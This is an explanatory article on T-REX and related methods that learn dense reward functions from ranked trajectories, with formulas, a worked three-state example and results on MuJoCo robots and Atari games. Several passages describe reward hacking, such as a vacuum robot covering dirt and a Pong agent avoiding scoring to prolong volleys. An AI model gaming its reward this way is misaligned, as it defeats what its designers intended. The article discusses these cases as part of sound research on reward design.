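# Learning dense reward functions from ranked trajectories: T-REX and related methods

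## What problem does learning a reward from ranked trajectories address?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number the program receives after each action, and somebody has to decide what earns it. In a video game, the score often works as the reward, but other tasks have no ready-made measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, where it is unclear how to write a suitable formula in terms of the robot's sensors. A person watching two attempts at scrambling an egg can usually say which went better. Methods that learn a reward from ranked trajectories use such judgements. They take recorded attempts, or trajectories, ranked by quality, fit a function that scores each moment of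 an attempt, and train the program to maximise that score. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of these methods, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation).

### Basic terms

Half Cheetah is a common test problem in this field. It uses a simulated two-dimensional robot with one back leg and one front leg. According to the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* documentation, the goal is to make the robot run to the right as fast as possible.

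The program that learns is the **agent**, and everything it acts on, including the robot's body, is the environment. At each step the agent receives a **state**, which describes the current situation. For Half Cheetah, the state is 17 numbers: the height and tilt of the body, the angles of the joints, and how fast all of these and the robot's horizontal position are changing. The agent responds with an **action**, here six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torques at the thighs, shins and feet. The simulator then advances 0.05 seconds and produces the next state. The agent picks an action in each state using a rule called its **policy**, usually a neural network, and learns by adjusting that rule. An attempt lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds of simulated time. The sequence of states and actions from one attempt is a **trajectory**.

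The **reward** in Half Cheetah is the robot's forward speed minus an effort penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second with each of its six torques at 0.5 gets a reward of 2 − 0.1 × 6 × 0.25 = 1.85 on that step. The **return** is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, so a robot that did this for all 1,000 steps would have a return of 1,850. The agent tries to find a policy with the highest expected return.

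Many algorithms count later rewards for less. They multiply a reward that arrives *k* steps from now by γ<sup>k</sup>, where the **discount factor** γ lies between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a mild incentive to reach it sooner. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end. At γ = 0, the agent maximizes only the next reward.

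### Sparse and dense rewards

Half Cheetah's reward is **dense**. Any small gain in speed changes the reward on the next step, so almost every action gives some information about whether it helped. A **sparse** reward for the same task might be 1 when the robot crosses a line 100 metres ahead and 0 on every other step.

The sparse reward causes problems from the start of training. An untrained agent applies more or less random torques, so the robot twitches on the spot and never comes near the line. Every trajectory has a return of 0, and the learning algorithm has no basis for preferring one to another. The agent can't improve until it succeeds by chance, and even then the single 1 at the end doesn't show which of the preceding several hundred actions led to the success. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes rewards that only mark whether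 the agent has reached its goal as extremely sparse and inefficient for this reason. A common replacement is the remaining distance to the goal, which changes at every step.

Sparse rewards have the advantage of often matching what the designer wants. A completion flag records whether the agent finished the task, while a dense substitute records something that tends to accompany finishing it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of methods for writing rewards, describes a trade-off between rewards that are easy to optimise but poorly matched to the designer's intent and rewards that match it but are hard to learn from.

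One way to soften the trade-off is reward shaping: keep the original reward and add intermediate rewards that guide the agent. (Another, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions alongside it, is to train on a sequence of tasks of gradually increasing difficulty.) Shaping can backfire. In an example of Murphy's, a football-playing agent that receives a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it, step away and touch it again, and forget about the match. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. They give each state *s* a score Φ(*s*), the potential, and add to the reward for a move from *s* to *s′* the amount

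$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains reward for approaching the ball and loses the same amount when it leaves. Over a whole trajectory, the extra terms cancel except for a constant, so the best policy stays the same. But the designer still has to find a useful potential, which requires knowing what progress looks like.

A dense reward alone does not guarantee fast learning either. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) describes a small experiment with dense rewards, in which every state had its own reward value. One, produced by an optimisation procedure, had large differences between neighbouring states. Another left almost no difference in value between the best action and the next best. The same learning algorithm did much worse with the second reward.

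### Why not write the reward, or show the task?

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists four difficulties in writing a reward by hand. The agent may find a way to collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a robotic vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera sees no dirt may cover the dirt up. The designer also has to balance defining the goal against guiding the agent towards it. Some outcomes, such as the death of a patient in a cancer-treatment problem, call for an infinitely negative reward, which breaks the standard algorithms and forces the designer to pick an arbitrary finite number. And when a task has several objectives, the designer must decide how much each one counts relative to the others, which nobody may know. The 0.1 that weights effort against speed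 in Half Cheetah is a mild case of this last problem.

In practice people settle such numbers by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) drew on correspondence with researchers who had published work on self-driving cars. For eight publications, the researchers described how they had arrived at their rewards. In all eight cases they had started from a weighted sum and adjusted the weights or the terms until the trained car behaved acceptably. That is a small sample from one field, but a controlled study of reward design by experts is consistent with it. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) found that experts tuned rewards too closely to the set-up in front of them. The experts also tended to judge how good each state and action was relative to others, whereas the algorithm maximises the total reward. For example, a bonus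 of 1 for every step on which a running robot stays upright looks harmless, but over 1,000 steps it adds up to 1,000, and a robot can collect all of it by standing still and never risking a fall.

Experienced designers also run into these problems. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* examined the walking and crawling tasks in HumanoidBench, a benchmark for simulated humanoid robots that comes with its own reward functions. Of 67 trained policies, 9 scored above 75% of the reference reward, and human raters judged the movement of all 9 unnatural. The researchers then scripted two policies, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both scored comparably. The ratings came from only two people, both authors, but the scripted policies show the flaw in the rewards without relying on ratings.

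Demonstrations are the obvious alternative to a hand-written reward, but they require someone who can perform the task well. Brown and colleagues mention a non-expert who guides a robot's arm through a household chore, and note that even relative experts play complex video games imperfectly. Christiano and colleagues point to the difficulty of demonstrating behaviour for robots with many joints and a body unlike a human one. Half Cheetah is such a robot, and a demonstrator would have to choose six torques twenty times a second. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) observed in *APRIL* that in swarm robotics, where many simple robots act together, an expert can hardly write a reward or demonstrate the target behaviour, but can often still rank what the robots do.

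### Three sources of a reward

A **hand-specified reward** is an explicit formula, such as speed minus effort in Half Cheetah. A person writes it, or now has a language model write it. It needs no data about behaviour and anyone can read it, but it has all the difficulties above.

**Inverse reinforcement learning** (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrations, usually by looking for one under which the demonstrator's behaviour is near-optimal, so the designer doesn't have to write the reward function by hand. However, if the demonstrator performed poorly, the agent will tend to perform poorly too, because the method treats the demonstrator's mistakes as part of the goal.

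To compare two trajectories, a person only needs to tell which is better. T-REX looks for a reward that gives the better trajectory of each pair a higher return. Brown and colleagues write that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) seeks a reward that "justifies" the demonstrations, whereas T-REX seeks one that "explains" their ranking. A reward that explains the ranking may rate some unseen behaviour above all the demonstrations.

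### The Bradley–Terry model

A comparison contains no numbers, so a method that learns from comparisons needs some assumption to connect "this one is better" with a difference in return. Nearly all the work in this line borrows the assumption from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way to derive scores from paired comparisons. In words, the chance that a person prefers one trajectory to another depends only on the difference between their returns. It is one half when the returns are equal and approaches certainty as the gap widens. If *R*(*A*) and *R*(*B*) are the returns of two trajectories, then

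$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{R(B)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(B) - R(A))}}.$$

Suppose a learned reward gives one 50-step clip of the running robot an average of 0.06 per step and another an average of 0.10. The returns are 3 and 5, a difference of 2, so the predicted probability that a viewer prefers the second clip is 1/(1 + e<sup>−2</sup>), or about 0.88. A difference of 1 would give about 0.73, and a difference of 4 about 0.98. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference in two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

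The formula also gives a way to fit the reward. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current reward assigned to the person's actual choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the viewer does prefer the second clip and about 2.13 if the viewer prefers the first, in which case training shifts the per-step scores to reduce it. The same pairwise loss trains reward models for language models, and Yu and colleagues place InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, in the same category as Christiano's game-playing and robotic agents.

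Adding the same amount to both returns does not change the model's prediction, so comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine the zero point of the reward. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned reward to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training on it. The formula also implies that people almost never err when the gap in returns is large, but tired or distracted raters do. They therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which lowers the 0.88 in the example to about 0.84. Their version also adds up rewards without discounting, which treats the rater as indifferent to when in the clip something good happens.

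### From 2011 to T-REX

This line of work began with two papers from 2011. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had a robot demonstrate a candidate policy and asked an expert to rank it against earlier ones. They used the rankings to learn an estimate of a policy's return, then used the estimate to build new candidates, repeating the cycle until the behaviour was satisfactory. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, by Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011), was motivated by applications where numerical rewards are not naturally available, and trained an agent to rank its possible actions from most to least promising. A 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues sorted such algorithms by what they learn: a policy directly, a model that predicts which of two options the expert prefers, or, as in T-REX, a numerical function that scores behaviour.

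The early systems handled only small problems. Christiano and colleagues describe the tasks in Akrour's later papers as having at most four degrees of freedom in the continuous case, with rewards that were linear in hand-written features. In 2017 they used neural networks on much larger problems. They showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long and fitted a reward to the answers with the Bradley–Terry loss. They kept asking for comparisons while the agent trained on that reward, so that new clips came from its current behaviour. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks. The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward existed. For example, a Half Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

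Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, addressed two weaknesses of this scheme. An agent that explores at random produces clips that are too alike for a person to compare usefully, and each comparison conveys very little information. They had the agent first imitate human demonstrations and then improve through comparisons. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents made progress with demonstrations but not from comparisons alone. Across the experiments, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. One variant generated comparisons automatically by assuming that any clip from a demonstration is better than a clip from the agent's early attempts.

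In T-REX, Brown and colleagues fit the reward once, using a set of demonstrations that somebody has already ranked, and then train the agent without further human input. They need only the states in each demonstration, not the demonstrator's actions. This takes much less labour than collecting thousands of labels, as in the earlier Atari work. But in that work, when Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the beginning, the learned reward captured only part of the true one. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to extremely long volleys. They concluded that human feedback has to continue alongside training. However, their early comparisons came from an agent that had barely begun to learn, whereas ranked demonstrations can range from very poor to fairly good. T-REX depends on that range containing enough information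 about what makes an attempt better for the reward to stay accurate when the agent's behaviour differs from the demonstrations.

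## How does T-REX turn a ranking into a reward for every step?

T-REX first fits a neural network that takes a single observation and returns a number, adjusting the network until higher-ranked trajectories have higher summed outputs. It then freezes the network and trains an agent by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the network's output at each step as the reward.

### From a ranking to pairs of snippets

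T-REX starts with a set of trajectories ranked from worst to best. For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues used 12 trajectories, which make 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 ranked pairs. That is very little data for a neural network, so T-REX cuts the trajectories into snippets. To build one training example, it picks two trajectories at random, takes a snippet of the same length from each, and labels the snippet from the higher-ranked trajectory as better. A robot trajectory of 1,000 steps contains 951 snippets of 50 steps, so two such trajectories can supply about 900,000 pairs of snippets.

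Each snippet inherits its label from the trajectory it came from, whereas Christiano and colleagues had people compare the clips directly. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) states the underlying assumption that if one trajectory ranks above another, any snippet of the first ranks above any snippet of the same length from the second. This is false for some pairs, which therefore get wrong labels.

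The two snippets have equal length so that a reward function can't rank them by length alone. If the better attempts at a game also lasted longer, a reward of 1 on every step would put the full trajectories in the right order without containing any information about how to play. Between two snippets of 50 steps, a constant reward always produces a tie. Equal length isn't strictly necessary, because one can also divide each total by the number of steps, as danieltakeshi points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences*, a detailed walkthrough of the method.

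### The loss and its gradient

The network, with parameters θ, gives each observation *s* a score r̂<sub>θ</sub>(*s*). The predicted return of a snippet τ is the sum of its scores:

$$\hat J_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} \hat r_\theta(s).$$

T-REX treats the two predicted returns as logits, the raw scores that a classifier turns into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. It then applies the cross-entropy loss, which for two options is the same as the Bradley–Terry penalty:

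$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log P_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat J_\theta(\tau_i)} + e^{\hat J_\theta(\tau_j)}}.$$

The sum runs over the sampled pairs, and τ<sub>i</sub> ≺ τ<sub>j</sub> means that τ<sub>j</sub> has the better label. Fitting the reward amounts to training a two-class classifier. *trex reward model*, the source code for a version of T-REX in the open-source library DI-engine, passes the two reward sums directly to the standard cross-entropy routine that programmers use for image classifiers. A tied pair can be included by giving each side a target probability of one half.

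The gradient shows how a label on a whole snippet changes the scores of single steps:

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} (1 - P_{ij}) \left( \sum_{s \in \tau_j} \nabla_\theta \hat r_\theta(s) - \sum_{s \in \tau_i} \nabla_\theta \hat r_\theta(s) \right).$$

Gradient descent moves the parameters the opposite way, which raises the score of every observation in the better snippet and lowers the score of every observation in the worse one. The factor 1 − P<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that the network gives to the wrong ranking. It is near 1 for a pair that the network ranks wrongly with high confidence, 0.5 for a pair with equal predicted returns, and about 0.02 when the better snippet's predicted return is higher by 4. The factor is the same for every step in a pair, and the label does not show which of the 50 steps made the difference.

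Everything in these formulas comes from recorded observations and the ranking. Fitting the reward therefore requires no simulator and no agent. Many methods of inverse reinforcement learning have to solve a reinforcement learning problem again and again, to find out what behaviour each candidate reward produces. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, note that learning from rankings removes this inner loop and leaves a supervised learning problem. (That paper introduced D-REX, a variant of T-REX that produces its own rankings.)

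The demonstrator's actions don't appear in the formulas either, so a video of somebody playing a game is enough, even if nobody recorded the button presses. But the network can't directly measure anything that depends on the action, such as Half Cheetah's effort penalty.

### A worked example

Suppose an environment has three states, *x*, *y* and *z*, and we have three trajectories, ranked from worst to best: (*x*, *x*, *y*), (*x*, *y*, *z*) and (*y*, *z*, *z*). Instead of a neural network, we use a table with one reward per state, all starting at 0. For simplicity, we compare full trajectories.

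At the start, every predicted return is 0, so every probability is one half. Each of the three pairs has a penalty of ln 2, so the loss is 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08.

The gradient depends on how often each trajectory visits each state. The middle trajectory has one fewer *x*, the same number of *y*s and one more *z* than the worst, a difference of (−1, 0, +1). The best differs from the middle one by the same amount, and from the worst by (−2, 0, +2). The three differences add up to (−4, 0, +4). Each is multiplied by 0.5, so the direction of descent is (−2, 0, +2). A step of size 0.5 in that direction gives rewards of −1 for *x*, 0 for *y* and 1 for *z*.

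| Trajectory | Place in the ranking | Return at the start | Return after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*x*, *x*, *y*) | worst | 0 | −2 |
| (*x*, *y*, *z*) | middle | 0 | 0 |
| (*y*, *z*, *z*) | best | 0 | 2 |
| (*z*, *z*, *z*) | not in the data | 0 | 3 |

The better trajectory now leads by 2 in two of the pairs and by 4 in the third. The penalties are 0.127, 0.127 and 0.018, and the loss has fallen to 0.27. A second step of the same size would change the rewards by only 0.14, because the factors 1 − P<sub>ij</sub> have become small. The loss never reaches zero, so further steps would keep widening the gap between *x* and *z*, but more and more slowly.

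The trajectory (*z*, *z*, *z*) scores higher than the best trajectory in the data, even though nobody demonstrated it. This is the extrapolation in the method's name. State *z* was more common in the better trajectories, so the fitted reward gives higher scores to trajectories with even more of it. An agent trained on this reward will go to *z* and stay there if the environment allows it. That is the right behaviour if *z* is what made the better attempts better, but the wrong behaviour if *z* only happened to accompany something else that did.

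### Why the learned reward is dense

In methods like T-REX, feedback comes only at the end of a trajectory, but the learned reward is dense, as Verma and Metcalf (2024) observe in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*. This is partly because the network returns a score for every observation, though a network that always returned the same score would do that too. The scores become informative because one function has to account for many overlapping snippets.

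In one of the Half Cheetah experiments, Brown and colleagues had 12 trajectories of 1,000 steps and sampled 5,000 pairs of 50-step snippets. Those pairs contain 500,000 steps drawn from only 12,000 recorded ones, so each recorded step appears in about 40 snippets on average, with different neighbouring steps and compared against different snippets. The network gives the step the same score in every snippet. It also can't easily give very different scores to two nearly identical observations. Training therefore pushes it to base its scores on properties of single observations that are more common in the higher-ranked snippets, such as a high forward speed. Properties that are equally common in both snippets of the pairs cancel out, as *y* did in the example.

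Cutting trajectories into snippets also discourages a reward concentrated at the end. Suppose the better attempts at some task reach a finish line and the worse ones don't. A function that gives reward only at the finish line would rank the full trajectories perfectly. But most snippets don't include the finish line, and when neither snippet in a pair does, this function would give both a return of 0, for a loss of ln 2. To do better, the network has to pick up signs of quality that are visible along the way.

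### What the loss leaves undetermined

A dense reward can still give credit to the wrong steps, and the loss doesn't rule this out. In the three-state example, each trajectory visits *y* exactly once, so the reward for *y* cancels in every comparison. Rewards of (−1, 5, 1) therefore have the same loss of 0.27 as (−1, 0, 1). But with the first set, the best possible trajectory is (*y*, *y*, *y*), with a return of 15, and an agent would avoid *z*. Gradient descent left the reward for *y* at 0 only because it started there. A neural network starts with random weights, and any scores the data don't determine depend on those weights and on what the network learned about similar observations.

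Comparing snippets helps here. The first two steps of the worst trajectory are (*x*, *x*) and the first two of the middle one are (*x*, *y*), so ranking these snippets correctly requires *y* to score higher than *x*. Similarly, the last two steps of the middle and best trajectories, (*y*, *z*) and (*z*, *z*), require *z* to score higher than *y*. A reward of 5 for *y* gets the second comparison badly wrong, so training will lower that reward.

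In larger problems, the data never determine every state's reward in this way. Verma and Metcalf point out that many reward functions agree with any given set of preferences, and that with too little data the choice among them is arbitrary. The learned function may then give trajectories the right returns but distribute the reward wrongly within them, in which case it tends to fail on new behaviour. They therefore train a second network to predict what will happen next in a trajectory, and add a loss term that shifts the predicted return towards the steps this network relies on most. On Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, their agents reached a success rate of 80% with as little as half the feedback that earlier methods needed.

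In *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) fitted an ordinary per-step network with the Bradley–Terry loss and plotted its scores along segments of a Meta-World task in which the arm closes a box. The curve was almost flat, even at the steps that mattered. They argue that the loss stops separating two trajectories as soon as the better one is ahead. This is too strong, because the gradient factor is still 0.27 at a lead of 1, compared with 0.5 for a tie. But a lead of 4 reduces the loss to 0.02, and over 50 steps the network can reach that lead with an evenly spread difference of only 0.08 per step.

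This matters more on some tasks than others. With 100 labelled pairs, agents trained on the ordinary network's reward closed the box in 1.6% of attempts. When Gao and colleagues gave more weight to steps that resembled an expert demonstration, success rose to 46.8%. On a lever-pulling task, both versions succeeded about 98% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of assigning credit better, because only the weighted version had an expert demonstration to learn from.

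Small errors per step also matter more for the agent than for the classifier. An error of 0.02 per step shifts the return of a 50-step snippet by 1, but shifts the return of a full 1,000-step attempt by 20. In *VaDar*, Saxena, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot on long kitchen tasks, using a separate reward learned from preferences for each subtask. On two of the three kitchen tasks, the agent did not improve on the imitation policy it started from. The researchers suspect that small errors accumulated, but they did not test this separately.

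### How snippet labels become noisy

Shorter snippets make credit assignment more precise. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used preferences over full trajectories. It identifies credit assignment as a drawback of that choice and suggests that shorter segments avoid the problem. But in T-REX, shorter snippets also have less reliable labels, because a stretch of a good attempt can be worse than a stretch of a bad one.

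Consider two runs of Half Cheetah, one with an average true reward of 1.0 per step and the other with 0.8. The robot stumbles and recovers, so the average varies between 50-step snippets of the same run, say with a standard deviation of 0.3. If these averages follow a normal distribution, a random snippet from the better run has a higher average than a random snippet from the worse run only 68% of the time, so nearly a third of the labels for this pair are wrong. If the better run had averaged 2.0, almost none would be wrong. Wrong labels therefore come mostly from pairs of trajectories that are close together in the ranking.

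Training can tolerate many mislabelled pairs because correctly labelled pairs outnumber them, and the gradient sums over both. The mislabelled pairs also help keep the scores moderate. In the three-state example, all the labels were consistent, so nothing stopped the rewards from growing. When some labels contradict the rest, a large gap in scores produces a high loss on the pairs whose labels contradict it. However, this noise does not add information. The 5,000 labels in the Half Cheetah experiment all derive from the order of 12 trajectories, and if the ranking puts two trajectories in the wrong order, every snippet pair drawn from them inherits the mistake.

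*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* uses snippets too, but fits the reward to numerical targets. Each snippet's target is a share of its trajectory's estimated return proportional to the snippet's length, so a snippet that covers a tenth of the trajectory gets a tenth of the return. This also assumes that quality is spread evenly over the trajectory.

For Atari, Brown and colleagues reduced the noise by requiring the snippet from the better game to start no earlier than the one from the worse game. In the three-state example, the last two steps of the middle trajectory and the first two steps of the best one are both (*y*, *z*). Any reward function gives these two snippets the same total, yet the label ranks one above the other. The rule excludes this pair because the worse trajectory's snippet starts later. In a real game, it excludes comparisons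 between the opening of a good game, when little has happened yet, and a late stage of a poor one. The documentation for DI-engine's *TREX* bases the rule on a general assumption that later states in a trajectory are usually better than earlier ones. The code first picks a starting point for the worse game's snippet, then one for the better game's at or after that point.

Brown and colleagues found that the rule improved performance, and they suggest a second reason for it. The winning snippet tends to come from later in the game, so the network learns a reward that rises as the game progresses. That suits games in which a player clears bricks or enemies. But the rule would also favour anything on the screen that only marks the passage of time, so it adds an assumption about the task that the ranking does not contain. For the robots, where running at step 900 is no better than running at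 step 100, they sampled the snippets at random.

### Settings for robots and for Atari games

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on three running robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo (Half Cheetah, Hopper and Ant) and on eight Atari games. The racing game Enduro needed its own training data.

| | MuJoCo robots | Atari games except Enduro | Enduro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 5,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
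| Each side of a pair | 50 steps | 50 to 100 observations | a full trajectory, thinned out |
| Start of the snippets | random | better game's snippet no earlier | 0 to 5 initial frames removed |
| Input to the reward network | the robot's state | four consecutive frames | four consecutive frames |
| Reward network | five networks, each with three layers of 256 units | one network with four convolutional layers and a layer of 64 units | same as other games |
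| Training updates | 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Reward given to the agent | average of the five networks, plus a control penalty | network output after a sigmoid | network output after a sigmoid |

The robots have a small state and few trajectories, and a network can fit accidental details of the pairs it trains on. Brown and colleagues therefore trained five networks, each on different random pairs, and averaged their outputs to reduce the effect of details that only one network picked up. They divided each network's output by its standard deviation before averaging because the outputs can differ in scale.

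The Atari reward network takes a stack of four screen frames as input, because a single frame shows where the ball is in Breakout but not which way it is moving. The screen also displays the score. A network that could read the score, or just count its digits, would predict the ranking very well without learning anything about play, so Brown and colleagues blanked out the score and the number of remaining lives in every game. In several games they also hid other displays: the number of enemies left in Beam Rider, the car's position in the race in Enduro, the oxygen meter and the count of rescued divers in Seaquest, and the power level and inventory in Hero. Some of these displays matter for playing well. In Seaquest, for example, the submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, but the reward network has to evaluate the situation without the oxygen meter.

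On Enduro, an agent trained on a reward learned from short snippets did not score any points. Using full trajectories solved the problem, but there are only 66 pairs of them, so Brown and colleagues made 2,000 examples from altered copies. For each example, they removed up to five frames from the start of both trajectories and then kept only every third, fourth, fifth or sixth frame. The copies are shorter, which saves computation, and probably no two are identical. Their labels are more reliable than those of snippets because each trajectory covers the whole race, but they give the network less information about which part of the race made one trajectory better than the other.

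### Training the agent on the frozen network

Once the network fits the pairs, T-REX stops changing it. The agent then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the network's score for each observation replacing the environment's reward. Brown and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). This algorithm collects a batch of experience with the current policy, makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how far the policy can move in one update. In the Atari games, the agent trained for 50 million frames.

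For Atari, a sigmoid squeezes each of the network's scores into the range from 0 to 1 before the agent receives it, because PPO is sensitive to the scale of its rewards. For the robots, the agent receives the learned reward plus the standard control penalty for large torques. This penalty is specified by hand, not learned from the rankings, and Brown and colleagues describe it as a common safety assumption in robotics. It supplies the one component of Half Cheetah's true reward that the network can't measure, because the network has no access to actions. Dividing the network's outputs by their standard deviation also sets how much the learned reward counts relative to the penalty, so the rankings don't determine that balance. To check that the penalty didn't account for all of the agent's learning, Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the penalty alone, and it did not learn to move forward.

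The reward is finished before the agent starts training, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can replace PPO. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) at the video game company Electronic Arts wanted to train agents from recordings of play, without running the game. In *TROFI*, they fitted a reward with the T-REX loss and random partial trajectories, used it to score every step in the recordings, and trained the agent with an algorithm that keeps its actions close to the recorded ones. In some runs they ranked only 5% of the trajectories. The network could still score the other 95% because it needs only the observation.

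*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a different way to learn from demonstrators of mixed ability, criticises T-REX for optimising a fixed reward even when the agent reaches states absent from the demonstrations. The fixed reward did no harm in the three-state example because (*z*, *z*, *z*) is a new sequence of familiar states. But a Half Cheetah that outruns every demonstration moves at speeds the network never scored during training, and its progress depends on whether the scores keep rising correctly at those speeds.

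## Do agents trained this way outperform the demonstrations they learned from?

T-REX agents usually outperformed their demonstrations in the original experiments. In 2019, Brown and colleagues gave T-REX deliberately poor demonstrations for three simulated robots and eight Atari games. The resulting agents beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and clearly beat it on two of the three robots. In some of these games, though, an agent can beat such weak demonstrations without any learned reward.

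### The 2019 experiments

Brown and colleagues generated the demonstrations by training an agent with PPO on the true reward, saving copies of it at regular intervals as it improved, and recording the copies' attempts. They ranked the attempts by true return and trained the reward network on the ranked attempts, without giving it the returns. They then trained the T-REX agent on the learned reward. For the robots, they added the control penalty, which is also part of the true reward.

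For the robots, the researchers saved about 100 copies of the agent and recorded one trajectory of 1,000 steps from each. T-REX received only the worst of these trajectories. The table shows how far each robot travelled. The T-REX distances are averages over 25 attempts from five training runs.

| Robot | Demonstrations used | Best demonstration (metres) | T-REX agent (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
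| Half Cheetah | worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 |
| Half Cheetah | worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 |
| Half Cheetah | worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 |
| Hopper | worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 |
| Hopper | worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 |
| Hopper | worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 |
| Ant | worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Ant | worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 |

With 24 demonstrations, the Half Cheetah agent covered 143 metres in 50 seconds, averaging 2.9 metres per second. The best demonstration averaged 1.8, so the learned scores evidently kept rising at speeds absent from the data. This is fairly easy in Half Cheetah because forward speed is one of the 17 numbers in the state, and the true reward rises linearly with it. The reward networks use ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged, so each network computes a function made of straight-line pieces. Far enough outside the training data, its score continues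 along a straight line, which matches the shape of the true reward.

The agents still resembled their demonstrators. The robot crawled in the nine worst Half Cheetah demonstrations, and the T-REX agent trained on them learned a similar crawl but went almost four times as far. With 24 demonstrations, it learned a gait that Brown and colleagues describe as near-optimal.

Ant was the exception. With 40 demonstrations, the agent covered 7 metres, while the best demonstration covered 55. An agent trained on the true reward covered 182 metres, so much better performance was possible. Brown and colleagues attribute the failure to a weaker correlation between the learned and the true reward.

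For each Atari game, T-REX learned from 12 full episodes played by agents at different points in their training. The last column of the table below comes from a separate experiment in the D-REX paper, in which Brown and colleagues trained agents with a constant reward of 1 per step.

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX agent | Agent with a reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
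| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,336 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221 | 69 |
| Enduro | 40 | 84 | 587 | 0 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 | not tested |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,346 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 747 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 1,033 | 624 |

T-REX more than doubled the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro and Q*bert.

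### How strong is this evidence?

Brown and colleagues tested the constant reward for D-REX because the sigmoid makes the reward positive on every step, so an agent might do well just by staying in the game. The test is also relevant to T-REX, which uses the same sigmoid, the same algorithm and the same 50 million frames of training. An agent trained on the constant reward also outscores the best T-REX demonstration in five games, though only barely in Pong and Space Invaders. In Beam Rider, it outscores the T-REX agent as well.

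Enduro and Seaquest give the clearest evidence that the learned reward contains information about how to play. In both games, an agent can make the game last indefinitely by doing nothing, so it learns nothing from a constant reward. Breakout is also good evidence, because the T-REX agent scored about three times as much as the agent trained with a constant reward.

The Atari scores are also somewhat inflated by selection. For each game, Brown and colleagues trained three agents that differed only in random seed, averaged each agent's score over 30 games, and reported the highest average. If such averages are normally distributed, the best of three is expected to be about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Someone without access to the true score couldn't select the best agent this way. The selection could matter in Seaquest, where the agent scored 747 and the best demonstration scored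 600, but it probably doesn't explain the sevenfold gains in Breakout and Enduro. However, comparing an agent's average with the best demonstration is a harder test than comparing it with the average demonstration.

An agent can also outscore these demonstrations and still be far from playing well. Ibarz and colleagues had used much stronger demonstrations for seven of the same games, and in six of them their best demonstration outscored the T-REX agent. Their best Seaquest demonstration, for example, scored 101,120.

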